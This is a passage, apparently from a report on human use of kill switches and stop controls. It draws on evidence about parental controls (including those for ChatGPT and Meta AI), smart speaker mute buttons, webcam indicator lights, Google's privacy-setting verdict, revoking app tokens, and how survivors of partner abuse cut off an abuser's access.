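A few days before the crash, another customer had borrowed the same Lexus, and its accelerator had stuck in the same way. He braked, shifted into neutral and pulled over, and he mentioned the problem when he returned the car. Officials recorded his stop only because the later crash killed four people.

His case shows that a driver could stop that Lexus, which weakens any claim that the controls made the crash inevitable. Perhaps he was calmer, had more road ahead of him, or knew to shift into neutral. Comparing many drivers like him with many who crashed would show which of these differences mattered, but drivers who stop safely usually have no reason to report it, and it is usually nobody's job to ask them.

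Investigators mostly hear about failures, so their files can greatly understate how often people use a stop. In a hypothetical set of 100 escalator entrapments, bystanders press the stop button in 90. Serious injury follows in 1% of those 90 cases and in half of the other ten. An agency that investigates only serious injuries would open about six files, and in five of them nobody would have pressed the button. It would conclude that people fail to press the button about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

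Investigation files are useful for finding out how a stop can fail. In one fatal accident, people walked past a marked, working button for more than 20 minutes, and no laboratory study could have established that this can happen. But the files can't be used to estimate how often riders fail to press the button, or whether a new sign has made them press it sooner.

Airlines routinely analyse data from uneventful flights, so they can count the cases that end well. An approach to landing is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway. The crew should then go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Pilots train for this and know which controls to use, and the aircraft responds immediately and unmistakably. Yet crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that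 Perez cites.

About 97 in 100 crews on a bad approach do not go around, although they know how to and have orders to. Nearly all of them land safely, which is probably a large part of the problem. A go-around uses fuel and time, makes passengers nervous and carries some risk of its own, and after each uneventful landing from a bad approach, the crew has more reason to think the rule is too strict. Similarly, a rider who has walked past many people slumped in stations, none of whom turned out to be in danger, has learned to expect that the next one is safe too.

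The comparison is limited because a pilot who continues is still flying the aircraft and correcting the approach, whereas the riders at Davis station left the machine running and walked away. Even so, it suggests that teaching people where a button is and how it works won't be enough to make them press it. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

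## What surveys and uptake figures show about parental controls

Surveys and companies' usage counts draw on whole populations, so they include cases where nothing went wrong, which accident files miss. Both are plentiful for parental controls, the settings that let a parent limit or shut off what a child can do on a device or in an app.

Companies probably offer parental controls to more untrained people than any other kill switch for a digital system. Using one takes persistence, because a parent has to learn that it exists, find it, set it up, keep it working when the child gets a new phone, and live with the child's reaction. But parents usually have weeks to do this, so panic and tight deadlines can't explain low uptake.

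### What families report

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) is an American non-profit whose members include Apple, Google, TikTok and Snap. For FOSI's *Connected and Protected* (2025), the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 American parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 which of their devices had parental controls set by the parent. Tablets came first at 51% and game consoles last at 35%. Fortune (2025) gives 47% for smartphones, 46% for desktop computers, 43% for laptops and 38% for smart TVs. The figures pool the answers of parents and children, though FOSI describes them as shares of parents.

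FOSI (2026) surveyed about 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia in March and April. Among families with a smartphone, 49% had parental controls on it, similar to the previous year's figure, and 68% had at least one household rule about using it.

Survey results can vary widely with the question asked. Mostafavi's *A third of children ages 7-9 use social media apps* describes a University of Michigan poll in which only one in six parents whose young children used social media had no parental controls. The poll covered younger children than FOSI did, and it counted any control on any app. Two in five parents also said that monitoring the apps took too much time.

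FOSI suspects that parents who don't use controls feel overwhelmed by how many there are, but this is its own interpretation. When Ipsos (2023) asked non-users for their reasons, 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% didn't know about the tools and 13% thought the tools didn't work. For the 29%, the controls were not discoverable. The 60% saw no need for the controls, so their decision counts as a failure to use them only if they were wrong about their children, which the survey can't show.

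Parents may well underestimate how many children use generative AI. In the 2026 FOSI survey, 27% of parents said their child had used it in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. A parent who doesn't know that their child talks to a chatbot has no reason to look for its controls. Some parents who do look can't set the controls up alone. Stephen Balkam, who heads FOSI, told Fortune that many parents in an earlier survey had asked their children to help.

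These attitudes seem to have changed little in fifteen years. Next TV's *FOSI Says Majority of Parents Use Online Safety Tools* describes a 2011 survey in which 53% of parents had used some parental control, and 60% of the rest said their own rules made controls unnecessary. Rules also need upkeep, and in 2024 the British communications regulator Ofcom found that parents seemed to be enforcing theirs less, which it attributed partly to resignation, according to The Independent. 42% of American parents of children aged 12 and under told Pew Research Center (2025) that they could do better at managing screen time.

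### What the companies counted

In March 2024, Snapchat and Discord told the US Senate how many parents used their parental controls, and NBC News reported the figures in *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. Snapchat had 60 million daily users under 18 worldwide, and 200,000 parents had linked their accounts to those of 400,000 teenagers. Discord, a chat service, had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States, and parents had linked to 15,500 children's accounts through a tool that was less than a year old. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, gave no detailed figures. However, Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report from January 2024 in which unnamed insiders put uptake on Instagram below 10%.

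Newer numbers came out in August 2026, when a group of states took Meta to trial in California over harm to young users. Internal documents covered two features that teenagers could turn on themselves: Take a Break, which reminds them to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that few teenagers had turned them on. These are not parental controls, but they show that optional limits reach few people even when no parent has to be involved.

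| What somebody measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Families reporting controls on a smartphone, 2026 | 49% |
| Teenagers on Instagram with parental supervision, end of 2022 | under 10% |
| Snapchat users under 18 with a linked parent, early 2024 | about 0.7% |
| Discord's American users under 18 with a linked parent, early 2024 | at most 0.6% |
| Teenagers on Instagram using Take a Break, before it became a default | 1.8% |
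| Teenagers on Instagram using Quiet Mode, before it became a default | 8.7% |

The trial produced no newer figure for the use of parental supervision. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, wrote to the Senate that the company's own data showed people in virtual reality overwhelmingly didn't use the supervision tools, but he gave no percentage in that answer (Sattizahn, 2025).

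The surveys and the companies' counts could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose 49 of 100 families use the limits built into the child's phone, but none has linked accounts on Snapchat, perhaps because the phone already blocks it after nine. A survey would find that 49% use parental controls, and Snapchat would count zero. The gap is wider still because the companies' percentages are based on accounts, and one teenager may have several.

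Some of the gap probably comes from parents overreporting their use of controls. A parent may remember setting a limit on a phone that the child has since replaced, or may give the answer they think a responsible parent should give. To find out how much of the gap this explains, researchers would have to ask parents about their controls and then check the devices.

Satisfaction figures also need care, because they leave out families that tried a control and gave up. In the 2026 FOSI survey, 81% to 86% of parents and children in families that used a control said it worked, depending on the control. If 100 families try a time limit, 40 abandon it and 50 of the remaining 60 are happy, then 83% of users are satisfied but only half of those who tried it are. Meta's publicity gave parents only a retention figure. A 2021 blog post by Mosseri announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take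 a Break reminders kept them on. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* points out that this is compatible with only 1.8% using the feature, because retention doesn't measure how many people adopt it.

It is also unclear how much parental controls help the families that use them. FOSI found that parents who reported less screen time were more likely to have installed controls, and concluded that controls can reduce screen time. But strict parents may both limit screen time and install controls. According to Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, an addiction specialist told jurors in New Mexico that an unpublished Meta study, Project MYST, had found that parental involvement had little effect on children's problematic use. However, involvement covers far more than software, and the specialist was testifying in the state's case against Meta.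 Neither study randomly assigned controls to some families and not others, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the software from that of the parents who install it.

### Linking a ChatGPT account

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how they worked in late 2026. A parent opens the settings, chooses "Parental controls", adds a family member and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. The teenager can also send the invitation. Either way, the other person has to accept, so a teenager can refuse a parent's invitation by ignoring it. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so a second parent in the household has no controls.

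Once the accounts are linked, the parent can change eleven settings. One, a filter for sensitive content such as graphic material and romantic roleplay, restricts the teenager from the start. The others restrict nothing until the parent changes them. Voice, image generation, saved memories and a browser that the AI operates by itself are on by default, and so is the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models.

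No switch turns ChatGPT off altogether. The nearest equivalent is "Quiet hours", a schedule of times when the teenager can't use it, which is off until a parent sets it. Parents can change some settings by asking ChatGPT and pressing "Allow", a good solution for people who get lost in menus. But they can't set quiet hours this way, so they still have to find that control themselves.

Some switches are also hard to understand. Turning off "Codex network access" sounds as if it would take ChatGPT offline, but it only blocks internet access for code that the AI runs. Search, connected apps and the AI's browser keep working. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so if a parent switches something off because of a worrying chat, that chat may continue under the old settings.

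The parent can't read the teenager's conversations. She may receive a notification if trained reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI deactivates the account over conversations about violence. The notification describes the type of concern without quoting the chat. Even Consumer Reports gets this wrong. It tells parents that they can't see the history unless the child triggers a safety notification, but OpenAI says it doesn't share transcripts even then. The notifications are not real-time monitoring, and OpenAI warns that they may miss some dangers.

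Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their ChatGPT accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent loses both the settings and the safety notifications, and the parent's only protection is a message saying that the accounts were unlinked. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older.

At first, teenagers had to link to a parent's account to get the extra content protections. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) called linking the most effective way to get teenagers into the age-appropriate version until the company could predict users' ages, but conceded that a determined user could get around the protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August 2026 that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, now gets a teen version with the protections already on. A teenager who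 unlinks should therefore keep those protections as long as the system still has the right age, but would presumably lose any quiet hours a parent had set. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the age estimate is a weak point. OpenAI's announcements give no figure for how many families have linked accounts.

### Meta's switch for AI characters

Meta announced its own switch in October 2025, after leaked documents showed that its chatbots had made romantic comments to children. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised that parents would be able to turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Parents would also be able to block individual characters and see what topics came up. TechRadar's headline, *Meta is giving parents a kill switch for teen AI chats*, made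 the switch sound broader than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off Meta's general AI assistant, so a teenager who lost access to the characters could still chat with the assistant.

In January 2026, before parents could use the switch it had planned, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, and that the parental controls would apply to that version. The pause covered everyone who had given a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta suspected of being a teenager. Parents didn't have to do anything, and a teenager couldn't undo the pause by declining an invitation.

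Meta has mostly given parents more information about how teenagers use its AI assistant. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that from April, parents in five countries could see categories of topics that a teenager had raised. "Health and Wellbeing", for example, breaks down into fitness, physical health and mental health. In July Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October, again letting parents see topics but not conversations. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that parents worldwide can restrict teenagers' activity in that app as well as monitor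 it.

Such summaries help a parent notice a problem, though "mental health" in a summary could refer to a biology essay or a crisis. Only parents who have set up supervision receive them. When Instagram introduced supervision in 2022, Deseret News reported that the teenager decided whether to allow it and could remove it at any time, in which case the parent would be notified. ChatGPT's controls follow the same pattern.

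### How teenagers see the controls

The case for giving teenagers this much say rests partly on how they react to stricter software. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018), in *Safety vs. Surveillance*, analysed 736 reviews by children and teenagers of 37 parental control apps in Google's app store. They found that 76% of the reviews had one star, the lowest rating. The reviewers found the apps too restrictive and invasive, and wrote that they damaged their relationships with their parents. Angry users are the most likely to post reviews, so the percentage is weak evidence about teenagers in general. But the complaints fit what the apps did. Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) examined 75 such apps for *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* and found that 89% of the features served parental control, mostly through monitoring and restriction, while few helped teenagers manage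 their own behaviour.

If a monitoring app makes a child trust her parents less and stop confiding in them, they may end up less well informed than before they installed it. Stattin and Kerr's *Parental Monitoring* (2000), a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, found that parents knew about their children's lives mainly because the children told them, and much less because of surveillance. In the 2025 FOSI survey, 89% of children said they would feel comfortable turning to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe.

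The evidence that monitoring causes this is weaker than the argument implies. In another 2018 study, Ghosh, Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers and found that teenagers whose parents used control apps had experienced more online risks than those whose parents didn't. The apps may have made things worse, perhaps by discouraging teenagers from asking for help. But it is at least as likely that parents installed them after something had gone wrong, and a single survey can't show which came first.

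Defenders of parental controls can reply that these complaints are about spying, and that narrow limits the teenager can see should fare better, such as a bedtime cut-off, which doesn't expose anyone's messages. One small experiment supports them. In *Circle of Trust* (2020), Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski showed 17 pairs of parents and children an app that gave more privacy to messages from contacts the family had agreed to trust. Both parents and children preferred it to a conventional control app. But they were judging it in a study, and parents and children who get on badly are unlikely to volunteer for one together.

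The company counts weaken the reply but don't refute it. Discord's tool shows parents which communities a teenager has joined and whom the teenager has chatted with. This is much less than full surveillance, yet almost nobody had linked an account. A limit that teenagers would tolerate doesn't help if no one sets it up. But the counts don't distinguish parents who never sent an invitation from teenagers who turned one down, so they can't show that the narrow design failed with the families who tried it.

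Talking about the controls may matter as much as their design. FOSI found that parents and children in households that discussed online safety at least six times a year were more likely to say that parental controls succeeded. This is also a correlation, and families who talk easily probably have fewer fights about bedtime limits to begin with. *Balancing risk and reward* (2026), from the Australian regulator eSafety, also recommends early and ongoing conversations.

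### What a default does that a switch cannot

A default limit stays in place until somebody removes it, so it covers children whose parents are too busy to turn on an optional switch or don't know it exists. Anyone who wants the limit gone has to find the setting and change it. A default also applies to every teenager, so teenagers can't take it as a sign that their own parents distrust them.

Coverage can make up for a weak effect. The average benefit across all teenagers is

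share of teenagers covered × benefit to each one covered.

To do the same total good as a default that 90% of teenagers keep, an optional reminder that 1.8% use has to help each user 50 times as much. People who choose a limit are more motivated and probably benefit more from it, but a 50-fold difference is a lot to expect.

According to PPC Land (2026), Meta says that nine out of ten teenagers have stayed in the default content setting for ages 13 and over. Meta cites this as evidence that they accept the setting, but they could equally have stayed out of inertia, or because they need a parent's permission to loosen it. The reason may not matter much for their safety, but the figure shouldn't be taken as evidence that they approve.

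The best evidence would compare one feature before and after it became a default. Take a Break comes close, because Meta turned it on for all teen accounts in late 2024. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports Mosseri's testimony that this made the earlier low uptake "entirely moot". He told the court that usage had significantly improved, but the reports of his testimony give no new percentage. Most teenagers may also dismiss the reminder without reading it, in which case wider coverage would hardly change their behaviour.

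Companies have a reason to prefer optional controls, which let them say that a protection exists while few people use it. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's safety features, testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app and that Meta's leadership had refused to turn it on by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning such features on for everyone would have noticeably reduced how much people used the app. Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, made a related objection to Meta's supervision tools in Fortune (2026), arguing that children deserve protection whether or not their parents have enrolled. Internet Matters (2026), a British charity, wants more practical support for parents alongside safer design, so that the responsibility doesn't end up with families.

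On 26 August 2026, the judge in the California case signed a settlement that relies on defaults. ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18 in participating states. Instagram and Facebook will stop after a combined two hours a day, and most of both apps will be unavailable between midnight and 6 a.m. A teenager can't lift the daily limit without a parent's permission. Direct messages are exempt from both restrictions. The California Attorney General says an independent auditor will oversee compliance. Meta has until late February 2027 to make the changes, so nobody yet knows how many parents will agree when their children ask for more time.

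Turning safety tools on by default only helps if the tools work. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) tested the safety tools in Instagram's teen accounts, many of which are on by default. It judged 64% of them ineffective, according to EMARKETER's *Meta debuts global teen safety controls amid legal crackdown*. Fairplay campaigns against Meta's practices, and Meta said the report misrepresented its work. When a default tool fails, parents are less likely to notice than if they had turned it on themselves, because they never set it and have no reason to check it.

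A default setting also can't respond to a particular incident in a family. A mother who finds her son in a ChatGPT conversation that frightens her needs to stop it immediately. She would have to schedule quiet hours to start right then, which she can do only if he has already agreed to link his account to hers.

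## What interviews and device tests show about muting, switching off and revoking access

Most smart speakers have a mute button that turns off the microphones with one press. A parent can use it without an invitation, a linked account or a teenager's consent. If effort were the main reason people don't use kill switches, they would use this button often.

### Why owners unplug the speaker instead

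For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 owners of Amazon and Google speakers to keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home. None of the owners wrote in their diaries about doing anything to protect privacy around the speaker. In the interviews, 11 knew about the mute button, three had never noticed it, and three knew there was a button but not how it worked. Only two used it, one of them to stop a child from playing with the speaker.

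Nine owners said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker. One said she understood electricity but couldn't tell what the mute button was doing. One of the two people who had used the button said the only sign that it worked was that the speaker stopped answering. Four others thought muting defeated the purpose of a hands-free device, since they would have to walk over and press the button each time. Two people noticed the button during the interview and assumed that it silenced the loudspeaker, as it would on a TV remote.

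Several owners tried to stop the speaker by talking to it. Lau told the University of Michigan School of Information that people said "Alexa, stop listening", a command that speakers at the time did not support. A speaker that has really stopped listening can't hear a command to start again. Lau's suggestion of a request with a time limit, such as an hour without listening, would solve this.

Most of these owners worried little about privacy, so those who left the button alone usually had nothing they wanted to stop. The interviews are more useful for showing what would get in their way if they did want to stop something.

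The interviews are less useful for estimating how many people mute their speakers. In an earlier survey, *What's up with Privacy?* (2017), 47% of respondents said they muted the microphone on their voice assistant and 29% said they didn't. If 47% were the true share among owners like Lau's, a random group of 17 would include two or fewer such people only about once in 400 tries. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the studies recruited different kinds of people, or the participants had different ideas of what counted as muting. Some survey respondents said they muted the device whenever they weren't using it.

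Later studies found similar doubts about the mute button. Users interviewed for *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) found it inconvenient and sometimes untrustworthy. The researchers offered them two alternatives, a plug that cuts the speaker's power by remote control and a device that jams its microphone with ultrasound. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a set of interviews in Saudi homes, muting was common, but some people unplugged the speaker instead. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that a mute button doesn't show how it prevents recording, so people cut the power and then have to wait for the speaker to restart.

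### Controls that show their own state

Visitors have a harder time than owners because they didn't set up the device and can't check its app. In *Tangible Privacy*, Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020) showed a Nest security camera and an Amazon Echo Show, a voice assistant with a screen and a camera, to 19 people who had never owned either. Participants could confidently tell when a device was on, but not when it was off. Many imagined a sleep state in which the device looked off but might still be listening.

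The lights on the devices could mislead participants, who expected green to mean recording and red to mean stopped, as with traffic lights. On the Nest camera, a red light indicated a fault, and the camera could go on recording. The camera could also be recording with no light showing, because until 2019 owners could disable the light in the settings. Some participants said they would feel the device to see whether it was warm.

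All but two participants preferred physical controls, such as a shutter over the lens. Ahmad and colleagues call a control "tangible" if people can operate or check it by touch and it leaves no doubt about whether the sensor is active. A lens cap is tangible in this sense, unlike an indicator light. Microphones are harder to block because sound passes through most covers. Participants could suggest little more than muffling the device with a blanket or playing loud music. One concluded that the Nest camera had no microphone because he couldn't see one.

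Ahmad, Akter and colleagues tried to design the microphone's equivalent of a lens cap (*Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, 2022). In one of six designs, sliding a switch pulled a plug out of its socket behind a transparent cover. The other designs replaced the switch with a phone app, the visible plug with a light or an app message, or both. The researchers asked 261 people to imagine having a private conversation in a hotel room next to one of these devices. Participants rated the built-in physical controls as more trustworthy and more usable than the alternatives.

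People based those ratings on pictures and didn't have to find or use a switch. The ratings also measure belief, which can be wrong, since a manufacturer could build a plug that moves convincingly while a second microphone stays connected. A shutter is better evidence because anyone who can see it covering the lens knows the camera can't film them.

But a shutter works only if people remember to close it. In *Smart Webcam Cover*, Do, Park and colleagues (2021) report that 61.5% of 200 surveyed users sometimes forgot to put the cover back after using their webcam. They designed a film that covers the lens by default and turns transparent only when the user chooses. This helps people who forget, but they again have to trust an electronic mechanism.

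### How often people notice a camera light

People have to notice an indicator light before they can interpret it. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. The webcam recorded for ten seconds, with its blue light on, while each person read, wrote, played a game or watched a video on a laptop, and again while they answered questions on paper in front of it.

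Afterwards, 28% mentioned the light or the camera when asked whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task. The share rose to 45% when they could pick the light from a list. The higher figure fits the recordings better, as they show that 49% of people looked at the camera. For the paper task, nobody mentioned the light unprompted and only 5% picked it from the list.

A second experiment added a red camera symbol that flashed across the whole screen and then shrank into a corner.

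| What people reported when given a list | Blue light only (37 people) | Blue light and red symbol (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the indicator, computer task | 41% | 93% |
| Said the webcam had recorded, computer task | 38% | 25% |
| Noticed the indicator, paper task | 5% | 59% |
| Said the webcam had recorded, paper task | 5% | 18% |

With the symbol, most people noticed the warning, but many did not understand it. Some remembered only red arrows or shapes. The last figures for each task may be too low, because people could tick several answers and some may have stopped at the first that applied. Even so, a warning that 93% of people see is of limited use if only a quarter can say that the camera was recording them.

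Ten seconds is also short. If people had an independent 5% chance of noticing the light in every ten seconds, about 79% would notice it within five minutes. The real figure is probably lower, because most people who looked at the camera during the computer task did so as soon as the light came on. This suggests that a steady light attracts less attention than one that has just come on.

People can also notice a webcam's light and dismiss it. In a separate survey of 492 webcam owners, 19 said the light had come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them thought this was normal or somebody's mistake. The nineteenth had a computer infected with ransomware and covered the lens with black tape.

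Camera glasses bring the problem into public places, where strangers need to be able to see the recording light. In the YouTube videos studied in *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), wearers of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses reported that the light was hard to see in daylight and that many people nearby didn't know what it meant. One wearer noted that covering the light didn't prevent recording. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people strongly preferred a physical shutter to a light. Bystanders who recognise the light still have no switch, and can only walk away or ask the wearer to stop.

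### When "off" does not mean off

Device tests can show whether the owners who unplugged their devices had good reason to. In *Are You Really Muted?*, Yang, West and colleagues (2022) examined the mute buttons in video-call apps. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the vast majority of the apps they tried kept access to the microphone while the user was muted.

An app can have an innocent reason for this, because it has to detect speech to warn people that they are talking while muted. But one app also sent statistics about the sound to its maker's servers. Yang and colleagues intercepted these data and trained a program to guess which of six activities, such as cooking, cleaning and typing, the muted person was doing. The program was right 82% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The test shows that the data could reveal activities at home, but not that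 the company used them that way. The mute button kept callers' voices out of the meeting, which is what most of them care about, but they couldn't know from its label that the app was still measuring the sound in the room.

Switches in a phone's operating system can have similar gaps. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) found that some Android phones keep supplying detailed motion readings to an app with an active camera session, even after the user turns off the microphone and camera. Those readings are affected by vibrations from the phone's loudspeaker, so an app could use them to eavesdrop on what the speaker is playing.

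The largest known dispute over an "off" setting concerns Google. An account setting called Web & App Activity, along with a sub-setting, controls whether Google saves a person's activity. People who had switched it off sued because Google still received data about their use of other companies' apps, many of which contain Google's analytics code. Google replied that the data were anonymous and weren't tied to anyone's account. Law360 reported that one of Google's expert witnesses defended the decision not to mention this up front as "good UI design" that spared users "cognitive overload". Short labels help people, but this one left out the most important fact about the switch, which was that Google would still receive data when it was off.

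In September 2025, a jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and awarded the users $425.7 million, but cleared it of violating a California law on computer access. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* reports Google's response that the jury misunderstood its products and that it honours people's choice to turn off personalisation.

Mawson (2026), in *Did Google spy on you?*, puts the group at about 98 million users and 174 million devices. Fortune (2025) calculated an award of about $4 per device, but Mawson's figures give about $2.45 per device, and $4 is closer to the amount per user. The size of the group suggests that tens of millions of people use a privacy switch when they can find one, though it doesn't show what share of all Google users they are.

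The switch still does not stop the collection, even though the plaintiffs won the case. In the *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to ban the practice or to make Google hand over $2.36 billion in profits. He reasoned that Google's wrong was misleading people, and that it had since corrected its wording. The settings page now warns that Google can collect data not associated with an account "regardless of these settings".

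MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) reports that around the start of September 2026 the judge again declined to set the verdict aside. Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

### How one false "off" affects other controls

One participant in Lau's study who didn't own a smart speaker argued that his phone could be recording even though he had muted it, and that an Amazon Echo could also record after someone pressed its mute button. This is reasonable if the makers of both devices have similar motives and he can't inspect either device.

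One failed "off" switch can lower a person's trust in other switches. Suppose a woman believes that nine in ten manufacturers are careful and make switches that work 99% of the time, while the rest are careless and make switches that work 60% of the time. She would put the chance that an unfamiliar switch works at about 95%. If she then learns that one company's switch failed, she should think there is an 82% chance that the company is careless and a 67% chance that its next switch will work. If she thinks companies tend to behave alike, she should trust its rivals less too.

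Once a user has lost trust in a mute button, good experiences can't easily restore that trust. A muted microphone looks the same from the outside whether or not it is still recording, so a hundred successful uses give the user almost no new evidence that the button works.

The effect of distrust on behaviour is less certain. A user might unplug the speaker, which does switch it off, or decide that no setting is worth the trouble. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants in an experiment about a false "off" on one device, then counting how many in each half use the mute button on another.

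### Four ways to cut off one app

People often have to withdraw a permission they gave months earlier. For example, a man might use a photo-book app to make a birthday present, signing in with his Google account and letting the app read his stored pictures. Google gives the company's server an access token, which lets it read the pictures without his password. A year later, he wants to end the company's access.

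| What he does | What this ends | What can stay active |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the app | The program on his phone | The company's token, its copies of his pictures and any subscription |
| Signs out of Google on his phone | That phone's session | Sessions on other devices and the company's token |
| Changes his Google password | Access for anyone who has only the old password | Many tokens, although Google cancels those that can read Gmail |
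| Withdraws the token in his Google settings | The company's ability to fetch more pictures | Pictures it has already copied, his account with the company and any subscription |

Deleting the app does nothing to the token, though it feels the most final because the icon disappears. Changing the password doesn't end the company's access either, because the token lets the company in without it. Besides withdrawing the token, he has to cancel the subscription and ask the company to delete his account and pictures. If "Sign in with Google" is his only way into the photo-book account, he should do both before withdrawing the token.

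Each of these controls may work as designed, but no single screen shows the user everything that is still active. In Norman's terms, this is a wide gulf of evaluation, because the user can't easily tell what state the system is in. An AI agent connected to the account could hold the same kind of token.

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that 52% of 432 Google users remembered giving at least one outside app access to their account. The researchers then had 214 of them check their settings, and 67% had at least one such app. Some people may have forgotten the access they gave, and they can't decide to revoke a permission they don't remember. The gap between the two figures isn't a precise measure of forgetting, though, because the second group was smaller and had chosen to return.

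After looking at their settings, participants worried more about apps seeing basic personal information, such as an email address, than about apps seeing their calendars, emails or stored files. The researchers suggest that people extended their trust in Google to apps that connect to it. They recommend showing when each app last used its access and automatically cancelling access for apps that people no longer use. Automatic cancellation would have ended the photo-book company's access without the man having to remember it, but it would also break apps needed only once a year, such as those for filing taxes.

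### When another person holds the controls

After a separation, the person who needs to revoke access may not be the account holder. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke with 89 people, including survivors of abuse by a partner and professionals who help them. Many abusers needed no technical skill. They used the ordinary screens of a phone or account, which they could often get into because they owned the device, paid for the phone plan or knew the answers to the security questions. Changing a password doesn't help much if the abuser can answer those questions and reset it.

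Abusers can use connected household devices to cause physical effects as well as to spy. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people with first-hand or second-hand experience of abuse through connected devices, and recorded 39 cases involving equipment such as location trackers, thermostats and light bulbs. Victims struggled to prove that anyone was controlling a device. If the heating keeps changing at night, for example, the cause could be a former partner, a fault or a forgotten schedule. Victims who still lived with the abuser could do little to stop the abuser from controlling the devices.

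*Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019), by Havron, Freed and colleagues, describes consultations in which trained technologists checked the devices and accounts of 44 survivors. The technologists found signs of compromised accounts, risky settings or possible spyware for about half of them. These studies recruited mainly people who had experienced abuse or sought help, so they can't show how common the problem is after separations in general.

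Cutting off access can itself put a survivor in danger. If a woman stops sharing her location with her former partner, her dot disappears from his map, so he can find out without a notification. He may conclude that she is planning to leave town or has gone to the police, and he may turn up at her door. He can learn that she has used the stop from the same clear sign that reassures her it has worked. In the wager model, retaliation is a harm that may follow from stopping even when she is entirely right about the threat.

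For this reason, the consultation service combined technical advice with safety planning, in which a survivor and a support worker consider, before changing anything, how the abuser might react. Sometimes it is safer to leave a compromised phone as it is and make sensitive calls on another phone that the abuser doesn't know about. Someone who saw only the unchanged settings would wrongly count this as non-use.

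Apple added Safety Check to iPhones in 2022. Its "Emergency Reset" option stops sharing with all people and apps at once and helps the owner secure the account, while "Manage Sharing & Access" lets the owner review people and apps one at a time. Apple warns that others may notice when sharing stops, and the owner can press "Quick Exit" to close the screen if somebody walks in. With a single control for many permissions, a frightened person doesn't have to search through menus, but Safety Check can't change the password of a social media account that a former partner knows, or remove that person as the owner of the family's thermostat.

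Revoking access is especially difficult with cars because one person may drive a car whose app belongs to someone else. In December 2023, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described a Louisiana woman whose estranged husband could track her Mercedes. She was making the payments and a court had given her use of the car, but the company treated him as the customer and would not remove his access. She eventually had a mechanic disconnect the service.

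California responded in 2024 with SB 1394, which requires carmakers to end another person's remote access within two business days of a properly documented request from a driver. It also requires later models to let a driver inside the car disable remote access to its location. The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 sets a similar deadline for phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's plan.

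Two business days may be slow for someone being followed, because a request made on Friday evening might not take effect until Tuesday. A switch in the car would work immediately, without an account or a call to customer service, much like the manual stop that Perez proposes for connected ovens. But the car would also disappear from the former partner's app while the driver was on the road, so she needs to know beforehand what he will see. She couldn't learn this from a label that reads only "Location off."

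### One switch for every AI feature in Firefox

Most people who turn off AI features in a web browser face no such danger, but the controls are scattered. In February 2026, Mozilla announced a single switch for its Firefox browser in *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. The switch arrived in Firefox 148 later that month, after users had objected to Mozilla's plans to add more AI.

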